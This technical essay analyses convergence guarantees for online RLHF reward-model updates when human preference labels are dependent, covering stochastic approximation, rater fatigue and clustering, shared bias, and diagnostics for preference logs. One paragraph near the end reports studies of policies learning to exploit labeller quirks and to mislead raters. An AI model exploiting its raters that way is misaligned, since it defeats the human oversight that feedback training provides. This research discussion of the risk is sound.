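# Convergence guarantees for online reward learning when human feedback is not independent

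## Online reward learning as stochastic approximation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting version. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which the current policy generates new responses, people compare them, and training continues on all the comparisons collected so far.

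In online reward learning, the reward model can change after every comparison, and its parameters may converge, keep fluctuating, or grow without bound. Mathematicians have studied such recursions since 1951 as stochastic approximation, a family of iterative methods that search for the point where an average equals zero, taking small steps based on noisy observations of that average. The classical convergence proofs assume that the noise averages to zero given everything that happened before. Human labels can violate this assumption because one rater supplies many labels, grows tired, carries habits from one comparison to the next, and judges responses written by the model being trained.

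### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward update

Learning rewards from labels takes an assumption that connects the two. Most theory of RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952: the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. With the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), a prompt x and two responses a and a′, this means

P(a preferred to a′) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)).

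A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The mathematics becomes tractable when the reward is linear in its parameters. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian et al., 2025) assumes r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ, where φ is a fixed list of numerical features and θ is a vector of weights. One way to get φ is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, in which case θ serves as a new last layer. The predicted probability that the rater prefers a to a′ is σ(z·θ), where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) is the difference in features.

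Let y = 1 if the rater prefers a and y = 0 otherwise. The usual measure of misfit is the log-loss, −y log σ(z·θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ)). Its derivative with respect to u = z·θ is −y(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − y)σ(u), which simplifies to σ(u) − y, and the chain rule supplies a factor z. A step of size α(k) against this gradient gives the reward update:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α(k) (y − σ(z·θ(k))) z.

Suppose there are two features, one for factual detail and one for brevity. Response A has features (3, 1) and response B has (1, 2), so z = (2, −1). With current weights θ = (1, 0.5), the reward gap is 1.5 and the model predicts that the rater will choose A with probability 0.818. Suppose the rater chooses B. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by 0.1 × (0 − 0.818) × (2, −1) to (0.836, 0.582), and the predicted probability of A for the same pair falls to 0.749. If the rater had chosen A, the residual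 would have been 0.182 instead of −0.818, and the weights would have moved less than a quarter as far, to (1.036, 0.482).

The World Chess Federation adopted a version of this algorithm, the Elo rating system, in 1970. The winner of a game gains points in proportion to the probability of losing that their rating implied, and the loser gives up the same number. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, point out that this is gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with a fixed step, where each player has one feature and z holds a 1 for one player and a −1 for the other. Theorems about Elo therefore apply to reward updates of this kind when the games are independent.

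### The mean field and its zeros

A single update mixes a systematic push with the accident of which pair came up and how the rater happened to answer. To isolate the push, hold θ fixed and average the update over the long-run distribution of pairs and labels. The result is the mean field,

h(θ) = E[(y − σ(z·θ)) z].

If raters choose A over B 70% of the time, the average residual at θ = (1, 0.5) is 0.7 − 0.818 = −0.118. The average update therefore lowers the reward gap, and it becomes zero once the predicted probability falls to 0.7. When labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights θ⋆, the mean field equals E[(σ(z·θ⋆) − σ(z·θ)) z], and θ⋆ is one of its zeros.

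The zero need not be unique. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.847, so for the single pair above, every θ with 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.847 is a zero. The update moves θ only along z, so the limit depends on where the run starts. A run that starts at (1, 0.5) approaches (0.74, 0.63), while a run that starts at the origin approaches (0.34, −0.17).

More pairs shrink this set of solutions, but some ambiguity remains however many are added. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, and hence the preferences too. Chen and colleagues note that the constant may even vary from prompt to prompt. In the linear model, a feature that takes the same value for both responses to each prompt, such as the prompt's length, contributes zero to every z, so its weight never moves from its initial value. The comparisons must also link all the items. In Elo, if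 one group of players never plays the rest, no amount of data determines the difference in level between the two groups.

A separate problem is that if every rater prefers A to B, the log-loss keeps falling as A's reward increases relative to B's, so no finite θ minimises it.

The first of two standard repairs is to confine the parameters. Li and colleagues restrict θ to vectors whose entries sum to zero and whose length is at most a bound B, and Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti centre and cap the ratings after each game. Practitioners of Elo usually skip the cap, and the experiments of Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti suggest that ratings stay bounded without it when the step is small, but their proof applies to the capped version. A bound also limits how flat the logistic curve can get. Where a predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, a label hardly distinguishes a large gap from a larger one, and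 the mean field is weak. Li and colleagues measure this by the reciprocal of the curve's smallest slope, which can be as large as 2 + e^(2BL) + e^(−2BL) when no feature vector is longer than L. For BL = 5 that is about 22,000.

The other repair is an L2 penalty, which subtracts a multiple of θ at every step:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α(k) [(y − σ(z·θ(k))) z − λθ(k)].

The mean field becomes h(θ) = E[(y − σ(z·θ)) z] − λθ, which has exactly one zero, θ∞, for any λ > 0. Weights that no comparison gives information about now decay to 0 instead of keeping their starting values. The λθ term also biases θ∞ towards the origin. With λ = 0.1, the solution in the single-pair example is (0.31, −0.155), where the predicted probability is 0.685 instead of 0.7.

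### Step sizes and the differential equation

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed the general recursion in 1951, for a function of one variable observed with noise. When the function is the gradient of a loss, the procedure is stochastic gradient descent; the two are, as *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) puts it, one algorithm under two descriptions, root-finding and optimisation. Their conditions on the step sizes are still the standard ones:

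Σ α(k) = ∞ and Σ α(k)² < ∞.

Each unpenalised reward update moves θ by at most α(k) times the length of z. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, because otherwise the parameters could move only a finite distance and might stop short of the solution. Their squares must have a finite sum to control the noise. The variances of uncorrelated errors add, so the accumulated noise has a variance of order Σ α(k)², and when that sum is finite, the variance of the noise added after step k goes to zero as k grows. Step sizes of the form a/(k+1)^η satisfy both conditions when 1/2 < η ≤ 1. For example, estimating a mean with α(k) = 1/(k+1) gives the running average, whose convergence is the strong law of large numbers.

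Reward updates can converge without the requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the noise has a finite p-th moment, stochastic approximation converges if the step sizes have an infinite sum and their p-th powers have a finite sum. It also gives examples in which larger steps fail. Labels are 0 or 1 and features are bounded, so the noise in a reward update has finite moments of every order. Any step-size exponent η between 0 and 1 is therefore enough under the penalised update, but only while the noise has zero mean given the past.

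None of these conditions guarantees an accurate answer in a run of practical length. In a numerical example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a constant step of 0.05, which violates the condition on squared steps, settles at an error of 0.17. The step 1/n satisfies both conditions, yet its error is still 1.71 after 20,000 updates. By then its steps add up to about 10.5, compared with 1,000 for the constant step, so the iterate could hardly have moved far enough to reach the solution.

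One way to see why the recursion converges at all is to treat the step sizes as increments of time. The update is then a noisy version of Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation, applied to

dθ/dt = h(θ).

As the steps shrink, more updates fit into a short stretch of this time, their noise averages out, and the path of θ(k) approaches a solution of the equation. For the penalised reward update, h is minus the gradient of the expected loss, so solutions converge to θ∞ from every starting point by descending that loss. The argument first requires stability, meaning that the parameters stay bounded for the whole run. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes stability as challenging to establish in general, and convergence as easy to establish afterwards.

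In the penalised linear model, stability happens to be simple. If no z is longer than Z and α(k)λ is at most 1, then

‖θ(k+1)‖ ≤ (1 − α(k)λ)‖θ(k)‖ + α(k)Z,

so the length of θ never exceeds the larger of its initial value and Z/λ. Nothing in that line depends on how the labels arise: they could be correlated, biased or malicious. Reward models with many trainable layers have no such bound, and their loss can have many stationary points, in which case the differential equation may lead to any of several resting places.

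### Where the proof uses independence

A different proof goes back to E. G. Gladyshev in 1965. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karandikar, Rao and Vidyasagar, 2025) traces its history and compares it with the differential-equation method. In that comparison, Gladyshev's proof establishes boundedness rather than assuming it, but works poorly when there are several equilibria. For the penalised reward update, the proof takes only a few lines.

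Let D(k) = ‖θ(k) − θ∞‖² be the squared distance to the target, and let H(k) be the bracketed direction of the penalised update, so that θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α(k)H(k). Expanding the square gives

D(k+1) = D(k) + 2α(k) (θ(k) − θ∞)·H(k) + α(k)² ‖H(k)‖².

The step that uses independence is taking the expected value of H(k) given everything up to step k. If the next pair and its label are drawn from a fixed distribution, independently of the past, this expected value is exactly the mean field h(θ(k)).

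The rest is algebra. Because σ is increasing, the data term of the mean field never points away from θ∞, and the penalty adds a definite pull, so (θ − θ∞)·h(θ) ≤ −λ‖θ − θ∞‖². The last term of the expansion is at most Cα(k)²(1 + D(k)) for some constant C. Together,

E[D(k+1) | past] ≤ (1 + Cα(k)²) D(k) − 2λα(k) D(k) + Cα(k)².

A sequence that satisfies such an inequality is almost a supermartingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value is no higher than its present one. Robbins and David Siegmund proved in 1971 that if the α(k)² have a finite sum, then with probability one D(k) converges and the sum of α(k)D(k) is finite. The limit of D(k) must be zero, because the α(k) have an infinite sum and any positive limit would make the sum of α(k)D(k) infinite.

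The argument requires only that H(k) − h(θ(k)) have expected value zero given the past. This condition, which defines martingale-difference noise, is weaker than full independence. For example, the labels may differ in variance, and the variance may depend on earlier events. The proof does not cover cases where the next label's average, given the past, differs from the long-run average.

### Markov chains and mixing time

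The simplest model of such labels is a Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. For example, a rater might be either alert or tired. From one comparison to the next, an alert rater becomes tired with probability 0.1, and a tired rater recovers with probability 0.3. Over a long session, the rater is alert 75% of the time and tired 25%, whatever the initial state. These long-run shares are the chain's stationary distribution. If the states have these probabilities now, they have them at every later step.

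Suppose an alert rater picks the better response with probability 0.9 and a tired one with probability 0.6. The mean field uses the long-run average, 0.825. But if a rater who is tired now has a 0.3 chance of being alert for the next label, that label favours the better response with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. If the rater is alert now, the probability is 0.87. The error therefore does not average to zero given the past, and the step of the proof that replaced H(k) by h(θ(k)) fails.

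The error does average out over longer stretches, and the mixing time measures how long they must be. It is the number of steps after which the starting state has almost no influence on the present one. Formally, it is the first t at which, from the worst starting state, the distribution after t steps differs from the stationary distribution by less than a fixed threshold, often 1/4, in the probability of every event. In the example, this difference is multiplied by 0.6 with each comparison. For a rater who starts tired, it is 0.75 × 0.6^t, which drops below 1/4 after three comparisons and below 0.01 after nine. Fatigue that lasts for hundreds of comparisons would give a mixing time in the hundreds. Convergence proofs for Markov noise restore the failed step with a correction term whose size grows with the mixing time.

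### Four kinds of guarantee

"The algorithm converges" can mean several things, and papers on reward learning use at least four of them.

| Guarantee | Mathematical form | Typical step size |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure convergence | With probability one, θ(k) → θ∞ | Shrinking |
| Mean-square rate | E‖θ(k) − θ∞‖² ≤ C/k, or another explicit bound | Shrinking |
| Convergence to a distribution | The distribution of θ(k) approaches a fixed one around θ∞ | Constant |
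| Regret bound | Total shortfall over T rounds ≤ C√T, or another explicit bound | Depends on the algorithm |

Almost-sure convergence means that every run converges to the limit, except for a set of runs with total probability zero, so the guarantee applies to the single run that a developer carries out. It does not by itself give a rate. In *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) prove a rate for updates whose mean field is contractive, meaning that a full step along it brings any two parameter vectors closer by a fixed factor. With step sizes proportional to n^(−η) and η strictly between 1/2 and 1, the squared error of almost every run falls faster than n^(−ζ) for any ζ below 2η − 1. For η = 0.75, that is nearly n^(−1/2). However, each run follows this rate only after a random number of updates, which the theorem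 does not specify.

A mean-square rate applies at a stated number of updates, but it describes an average over hypothetical repetitions of the run. Mean-square and almost-sure convergence do not imply each other. If the error at step k is 1 with probability 1/k, independently at each step, and 0 otherwise, its mean square falls to zero, yet almost every run has errors of size 1 infinitely often. If the error is k with probability 1/k² and 0 otherwise, almost every run is eventually free of error, but the mean square stays at 1. The difference affects the choice of step-size exponent η. Nguyen and colleagues contrast mean-square convergence, which holds for every η between 0 and 1, with almost-sure convergence, which can fail when η is 1/2 or less if the noise is only assumed to have finite variance.

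Some convergence rates bound the loss but not the error in the parameters θ. In *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, Bach and Moulines (2013) gave an algorithm for logistic regression whose excess loss falls like 1/n without strong convexity (a minimum amount of curvature in every direction), compared with 1/√n for earlier methods. A small excess loss means good predictions on the kind of pairs that raters see, but θ can still be far from the truth along directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

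With a constant step size, the parameters keep fluctuating, so the natural convergence result is for their distribution around a point. For independent games, the Elo ratings form a Markov chain. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved that this chain approaches a unique stationary distribution exponentially fast, and that the average distance between a player's rating and true skill under that distribution is at most of order √K, where K is the step size. If the error scales like this bound, halving the error requires dividing K by four. The distribution is generally not centred on the true skills. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti bound both this bias and the spread, and average the ratings over time to remove most of the fluctuation. In their bounds, the squared bias and the variance are proportional to the step size, while the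 mixing time is inversely proportional to it.

Regret measures the reward lost during learning. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy in use. Chen and colleagues present an online RLHF algorithm that encourages exploration by adding to the log-loss a bonus for reward models under which some policy would do well. With a linear reward, its regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round falls like 1/√T. The constant factor is exponential in the size of the rewards. Under this kind of bound, θ can stay wrong forever in any direction that does not affect which responses the policy gives. The bound also does not guarantee that the last policy is good, since a few bad rounds at the end barely change the total. Li and colleagues therefore use the shortfall of the finished policy for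 the training stage and regret for deployment, where users receive every response the system gives while it is still learning.

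## Finding out in what way the feedback is dependent

Human labels can fail to be independent in at least six ways, and a theorem that handles one of them may not apply to another. The algorithm may choose the next pair based on earlier answers. A rater's mood or habits may carry over between comparisons. One rater, or one prompt, may supply many labels. Raters may share a systematic bias, their answers may change in response to the model being trained, and their standards may drift over the months of a project. Several of these can occur in the same stream of labels.

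### Which step of the proof fails

The convergence proof for the penalised reward update needs four conditions: the update H(k) has expected value h(θ(k)) given the past, the mean field h pulls θ towards θ∞, the squared length of H(k) has a bound that depends only on D(k), and θ∞ is fixed. Bounded features guarantee the third condition however the raters behave, so dependent feedback can cause problems only by violating the other conditions or changing what θ∞ means.

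Suppose an algorithm picks pairs about which the current reward model is unsure. The expected update given the past is then an average over the pairs it picks now, whereas h averages over a fixed long-run mix. Each label can still be independent of the past once the pair is chosen. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights θ⋆, the expected unpenalised update for a pair is (σ(z·θ⋆) − σ(z·θ)) z, which never points away from θ⋆, whichever pair the algorithm picks. The noise around the expected update still has zero mean. However, the expected update can vanish in directions that the chosen pairs no longer cover.

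Carry-over within a session makes the first fact false. In the example of the alert and tired rater, the probability of choosing the better response is 0.135 lower just after a tired moment than in the long run. With z pointing towards the better response, the expected update is off by −0.135z, and the expansion of D(k+1) gains a term 2α(k)(θ(k) − θ∞)·(−0.135z). This term has order α(k), the same as the pull. The proof tolerates errors of order α(k)² because their sum is finite, but errors of order α(k) can add up without limit unless they cancel over time.

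When labels are clustered by rater, their order matters. Suppose raters differ in how much they like long responses. If one rater's 400 labels arrive in a row, the early ones reveal that rater's taste, and the expected value of the next label reflects that taste instead of the population's. If each label comes from a rater drawn at random from a fixed pool, the noise has zero mean again and the proof holds. But θ∞ is then the best fit to that pool's raters, and another pool would have a different θ∞.

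A bias that all raters share doesn't invalidate any step of the convergence proof. If everyone chooses the longer response 5 percentage points too often, the expected update still equals a fixed mean field with a single zero. The parameters converge to that zero, though it may differ from what the raters value.

When labels respond to the model, the average update can move the model away from an equilibrium instead of toward it. For a single pair of responses, A and B, let u be the model's reward for A minus its reward for B, and let p(u) be the share of raters who choose A when the gap is u. The average update to u is proportional to p(u) − σ(u), so an equilibrium is a point where p(u) = σ(u). If p is constant, the difference falls as u rises, so the average update always moves u toward the equilibrium. If p rises faster than σ near an equilibrium, the average update there moves u away from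 it.

When raters' standards drift, the updates no longer have a fixed target, because the zero of the mean field moves. This adds to the distance the updates have to cover. Shrinking step sizes make the problem worse, since the corrections get smaller but the drift may not.

### Carry-over, order and fatigue

Some of the clearest measurements of carry-over from one label to the next come from crowdsourced language tasks. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) regressed each label on the worker's previous label, controlling for experts' answers. In one dataset, workers said which of two events happened first, a task similar in form to choosing the better of two responses. When workers who gave the same label throughout were excluded, the coefficient on the previous label was −0.511, so the odds of an answer were about 40% lower right after the same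 answer than after the other one. Workers may have expected the answers to alternate, or each item may have looked different by contrast with the one before.

Ratings of machine translations moved the other way, towards the previous score, with a coefficient of 0.030 for reliable workers and 0.192 for those who failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence task to 0.015 in the last third. This decline looks more like workers getting used to the rating scale than getting tired.

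Averaging over workers did not remove the carry-over, because all of them saw the sentences in the same order. In averages over 15 workers, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, compared with 0.18 for single workers. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which makes the carry-over independent across workers. It remains within each worker's sequence, so it still affects a reward model that updates after each label.

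Other evidence on order effects is mixed. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) mentions an annotator who tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after seeing several highly subjective ones in a row. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators scored several translations on one screen, and position on the screen made very little difference, but this is only weak evidence about the order of screens within a session.

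Signs of fatigue are harder to find. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether the use of antithesis in research papers was annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other annotator's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days but stayed flat within each batch, which fits drift between days better than fatigue within a session.

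Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a slower kind of carry-over: sustained stress or distressing material may shift what raters reward, and in the same direction for raters who share working conditions. They offer a hypothesis, five predictions and an audit protocol, but do not measure the effect. They note that the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little from preference ranking. Their planned pilot study would examine the outputs of public models, so it could not show that the raters' state caused any pattern it found. An experiment on a related task makes the general idea plausible. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 participants gave an average harm rating of 3.12 after researchers elicited their lived experience, compared with 2.78 among 44 controls (p = 0.029). What happens before labelling can therefore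 change the labels, but the elicitation was deliberate and the experiment did not test fatigue.

### Inconsistent raters and shared bias

Raters often contradict themselves, but this alone does not violate the assumptions of the proof. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and suppose that each answer independently matches a stable preference with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68 gives q = 0.8. Such errors slow learning and shrink the fitted reward gaps towards zero, but conditional on the past they still average out around a fixed mean field.

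Inconsistent ratings become a problem when they shift mostly in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. It included pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. For a pair about security research, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences largely cancelled, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For a pair about a nuclear reactor, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording had moved raters in one direction, and adding more raters would not correct this.

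Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within one theme of harm by the variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater's history. Raters below the median ratio gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. In simulated majority votes among five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm, leaving out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

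This figure needs some care because the ratio also counts people as inconsistent if they see real differences between prompts on the same theme. The paper's appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, which suggests that some votes were already close. The data are harm ratings of single prompts, so the percentage may not carry over to comparisons of two responses. The correlation of −0.65 between a rater's ratio and mean score is the finding that matters for convergence. In this dataset the less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their labels form a cluster with its own bias, and treating them as zero-mean noise would be a mistake.

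A response's position on the screen may also bias annotators. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in many languages, repeated 10% of its pairwise comparisons with the options swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Annotators may remember their earlier verdicts, which would inflate such figures, and *FiRE* (2026) gives this as its reason for not running the test on people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. However, the helpfulness scores for the individual responses favoured the second by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%, so stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

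Length has a larger effect. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and language models acting as judges did so in 64.9%. Some longer responses are better, so only part of this is bias. The same judges kept their verdict in just 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the responses changed, which matters wherever AI labels replace human ones. The design of the labelling form can also bias all raters in the same direction. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), raters marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when a question about hate speech appeared on the same screen, and 33.8% in a version that asked the two questions in sequence.

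Agreement between raters does not rule out a shared bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study platforms that ask one reviewer after another whether an existing label is right. Suppose a reviewer approves a correct label with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. If the reviews are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by about 2.7, and five approvals raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.993. But if the label favours the longer response and all the reviewers prefer longer responses, they may approve a wrong label as readily as a correct one, in which case the five approvals carry no information.

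Yang and colleagues prove that when reviews share a persistent bias, a method that assumes the reviews are independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also give conditions under which a new label resolves the ambiguity and further reviews of the old one cannot. Their model assumes that the bias persists, so the theorem does not show how common such a bias is.

### Clusters and the design effect

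*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the classic report of clustered comparisons. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors, who ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all decided by one person in one sitting. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfit in one pass. The paper attributes this to reuse, because each of the nine responses appears in 8 pairs and can be used in 8 separate updates.

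The remedy was to put all pairs from a prompt into one batch element. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same practice, with the loss averaged within each prompt so that every prompt contributes one grouped update. This handles the dependence within a prompt but not the dependence between comparisons made by the same rater. InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts, so 40 contractors sharing the work evenly would each have ranked responses to about 800 of them.

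Survey statisticians express the cost of clusters as a design effect. Take m labels from one rater, each with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. This is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between raters. The sum of the m labels has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent labels. For 50 raters with 400 labels each and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is

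1 + 399 × 0.05 = 20.95,

or about 21, so the 20,000 labels estimate an average about as well as 20,000/20.95 ≈ 955 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater can matter. If raters choose the longer response half the time on average, this correlation means that individual rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The standard error of the overall rate is then 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for 20,000 independent labels. The 20,000 labels from 50 raters therefore estimate this rate only as precisely as 955 independent labels would. Collecting ten times as many labels from each rater raises that number to 995, and with 50 raters it can never exceed 50/0.05 = 1,000. Spreading the original 20,000 labels over 500 raters raises it to about 6,800.

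The value of ρ differs between weights in θ. Raters may disagree about length but hardly at all about factual errors, and then the weight for accuracy, unlike the weight for length, benefits from nearly all the labels. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF raters, so 0.05 is only an illustration. They apply the formula to groups of raters working under the same conditions. With 200 raters per group, one label each and ρ = 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 is equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

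Their model also shows why correlation and bias need separate treatment. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of some choice by δ, the average probability of that choice rises by fδ, regardless of how correlated the labels are. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points. Correlation makes the estimate of the shifted average less precise, but improving the precision would not remove the shift.

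Short-lived carry-over from one label to the next increases the variance of an average far less than lasting differences between raters do. For the rater who alternates between alert and tired, successive labels have a correlation of 0.07, which is multiplied by 0.6 with each further comparison. The variance of an average over many labels is therefore only 1.35 times what it would be if the labels were independent.

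### Answers that follow the model, and drift

Online RLHF makes some dependence on the model unavoidable. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT allowed for new comparisons on the current best policy, though most of the data came from earlier, supervised models. The online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the need for comparisons of the trained model's own responses as one of the two main challenges of preference data. The pairs therefore change with every version of the model. Raters' answers to a given pair may also change, which would be a separate form of dependence. Some older algorithms assume that they do. One is COACH, mentioned in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), which treats feedback as a comment on the current policy.

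Training can also steer a policy towards responses that raters wrongly approve. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that training rewards models for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and that an evaluation by the same raters shows only that the model fits their judgements. The size of this effect is disputed. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* re-examined an experiment in which RLHF seemed to teach models to mislead people. It concluded that the risk was plausible but that the set-up had probably inflated the reported effects. It did not repeat the part with human raters.

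Feedback can shift sharply between rounds of labelling. In the checks made while building *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, the share of "accept" verdicts fell from 90.5% in the first round to 47.8% in the second. A reward model trained through both rounds would have received quite different feedback in each. But 16 people took part in the first round and 34 in the second, and they reviewed different sets of items, so we cannot tell from these figures whether anyone's standards changed.

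### Checks to run on a preference log

A developer can test for most of these departures if the log holds the right fields.

| Departure | Check | Fields the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries chosen from past answers | Inspect the selection rule | The rule, and the probability of each chosen pair |
| Carry-over in a session | Autocorrelation of residuals | Rater, session, time |
| Clusters | Intraclass correlation | Rater, prompt |
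| Systematic bias | Order-swapped repeats, items with known answers | Screen order, link between repeats |
| Response to the model | Residuals against model version | Versions of policy and reward model |
| Drift | Hidden repeats across weeks | Date, version of the instructions |

The residuals y − σ(z·θ) should come from a frozen reward model that did not train on the labels being tested. Otherwise θ changes with every label, and the model's own learning shows up in the residuals. The sign of each residual depends on which response is called a, so the analyst must choose a to suit the pattern being tested. The residuals can reveal position bias if a is the left-hand response, or a preference for length if a is the longer one. To test for fatigue, a should be the response that the model scores higher, since a careless rater chooses it less often. If the software names the responses at random,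 all of these patterns cancel out.

One can estimate the autocorrelation at lag one by subtracting each rater's mean residual, multiplying successive residuals within a session, and dividing the average product by the average square. Without the subtraction, a rater's lasting taste looks like carry-over from one label to the next. The subtraction biases the estimate by about −1/n in a session of n labels. For n = 20 this is −0.05, as large as many of the effects being measured. Shuffling the labels within each session many times shows what values to expect without carry-over. One session rarely has enough labels for a precise estimate. With 400 labels the standard error is about 0.05, so a correlation of 0.07 would be hard to distinguish from zero, whereas pooling 20,000 labels over raters reduces the standard error to 0.007. Each rater also needs a random order of prompts, because a run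 of prompts on a topic that the model handles badly produces correlated residuals even without carry-over.

For the intraclass correlation, let B be the mean square between raters and W the mean square within raters, from an ordinary analysis of variance of the residuals. With m labels per rater,

ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W).

At m = 400 and ρ = 0.05, B is about 22 times W, so a cluster effect of this size is easy to see. Multiplying each residual by the matching entry of z first gives the value for a single weight. The calculation assumes that items are assigned to raters at random; otherwise, a rater who handles all the medical prompts will look unusual. Grouping by prompt instead of by rater gives the corresponding figure for prompts.

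Ghafouri and colleagues advise repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error for a rater who is consistent 80% of the time is 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch random clicking but not to rank raters. Swapping the left-right order in half of the repeats also tests for position bias. In those repeats, a rater who answers at random picks the left side twice about as often as the right side twice, while a rater with a position habit favors one side.

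When annotators label the same items twice, the direction of their changes helps to separate noise from drift. In the study of annoying antitheses, two annotators each repeated 80 labels and kept 61 and 67 of them. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, as we would expect from random error. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, but two changes are too few to confirm the jump in that annotator's rate of "annoying" labels between batches.

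Residuals against model version are the hardest to interpret, because a new version usually coincides with a later date and often with new instructions. It helps to include the same set of old pairs in every batch. If the answers to these pairs change, the raters have changed. If only the residuals on new pairs change, the reward model probably fits the new responses badly. To learn whether the new model caused a change in the raters, a developer can randomly split them into two groups and, over the same days, show one group mostly responses from the old model and the other mostly responses from the new one, and have both judge the same old pairs.

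Analyzing residuals cannot reveal a bias that all raters share and the reward model can fit, because the model learns the bias and its residuals then average zero. Held-out labels from the same raters cannot reveal it either, because they contain the same bias. Finding it requires an outside comparison, such as items with known answers or a second group of raters who work under different conditions.

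## Queries chosen adaptively, with fresh labels

When an algorithm asks raters about the pairs it is least sure of, its data depend on earlier answers. In the mildest form of this dependence, the choice of pair may use every earlier answer, but once the pair is fixed, the new label follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same true weights θ⋆, whatever happened before. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* that the label is independent of the history given the pair and its context. Under this assumption, the convergence proof for independent data needs only small changes.

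### Dependent data, centred noise

Split the label at step k into its expected value and a remainder, ε(k) = y(k) − σ(z(k)·θ⋆). The pair's feature difference z(k) may depend on all earlier labels, but the algorithm fixes it before the rater answers, so

E[ε(k) z(k) | history, pair] = z(k) · E[ε(k) | history, pair] = 0.

The noise in the reward update is therefore martingale-difference noise, although the data are no longer independent.

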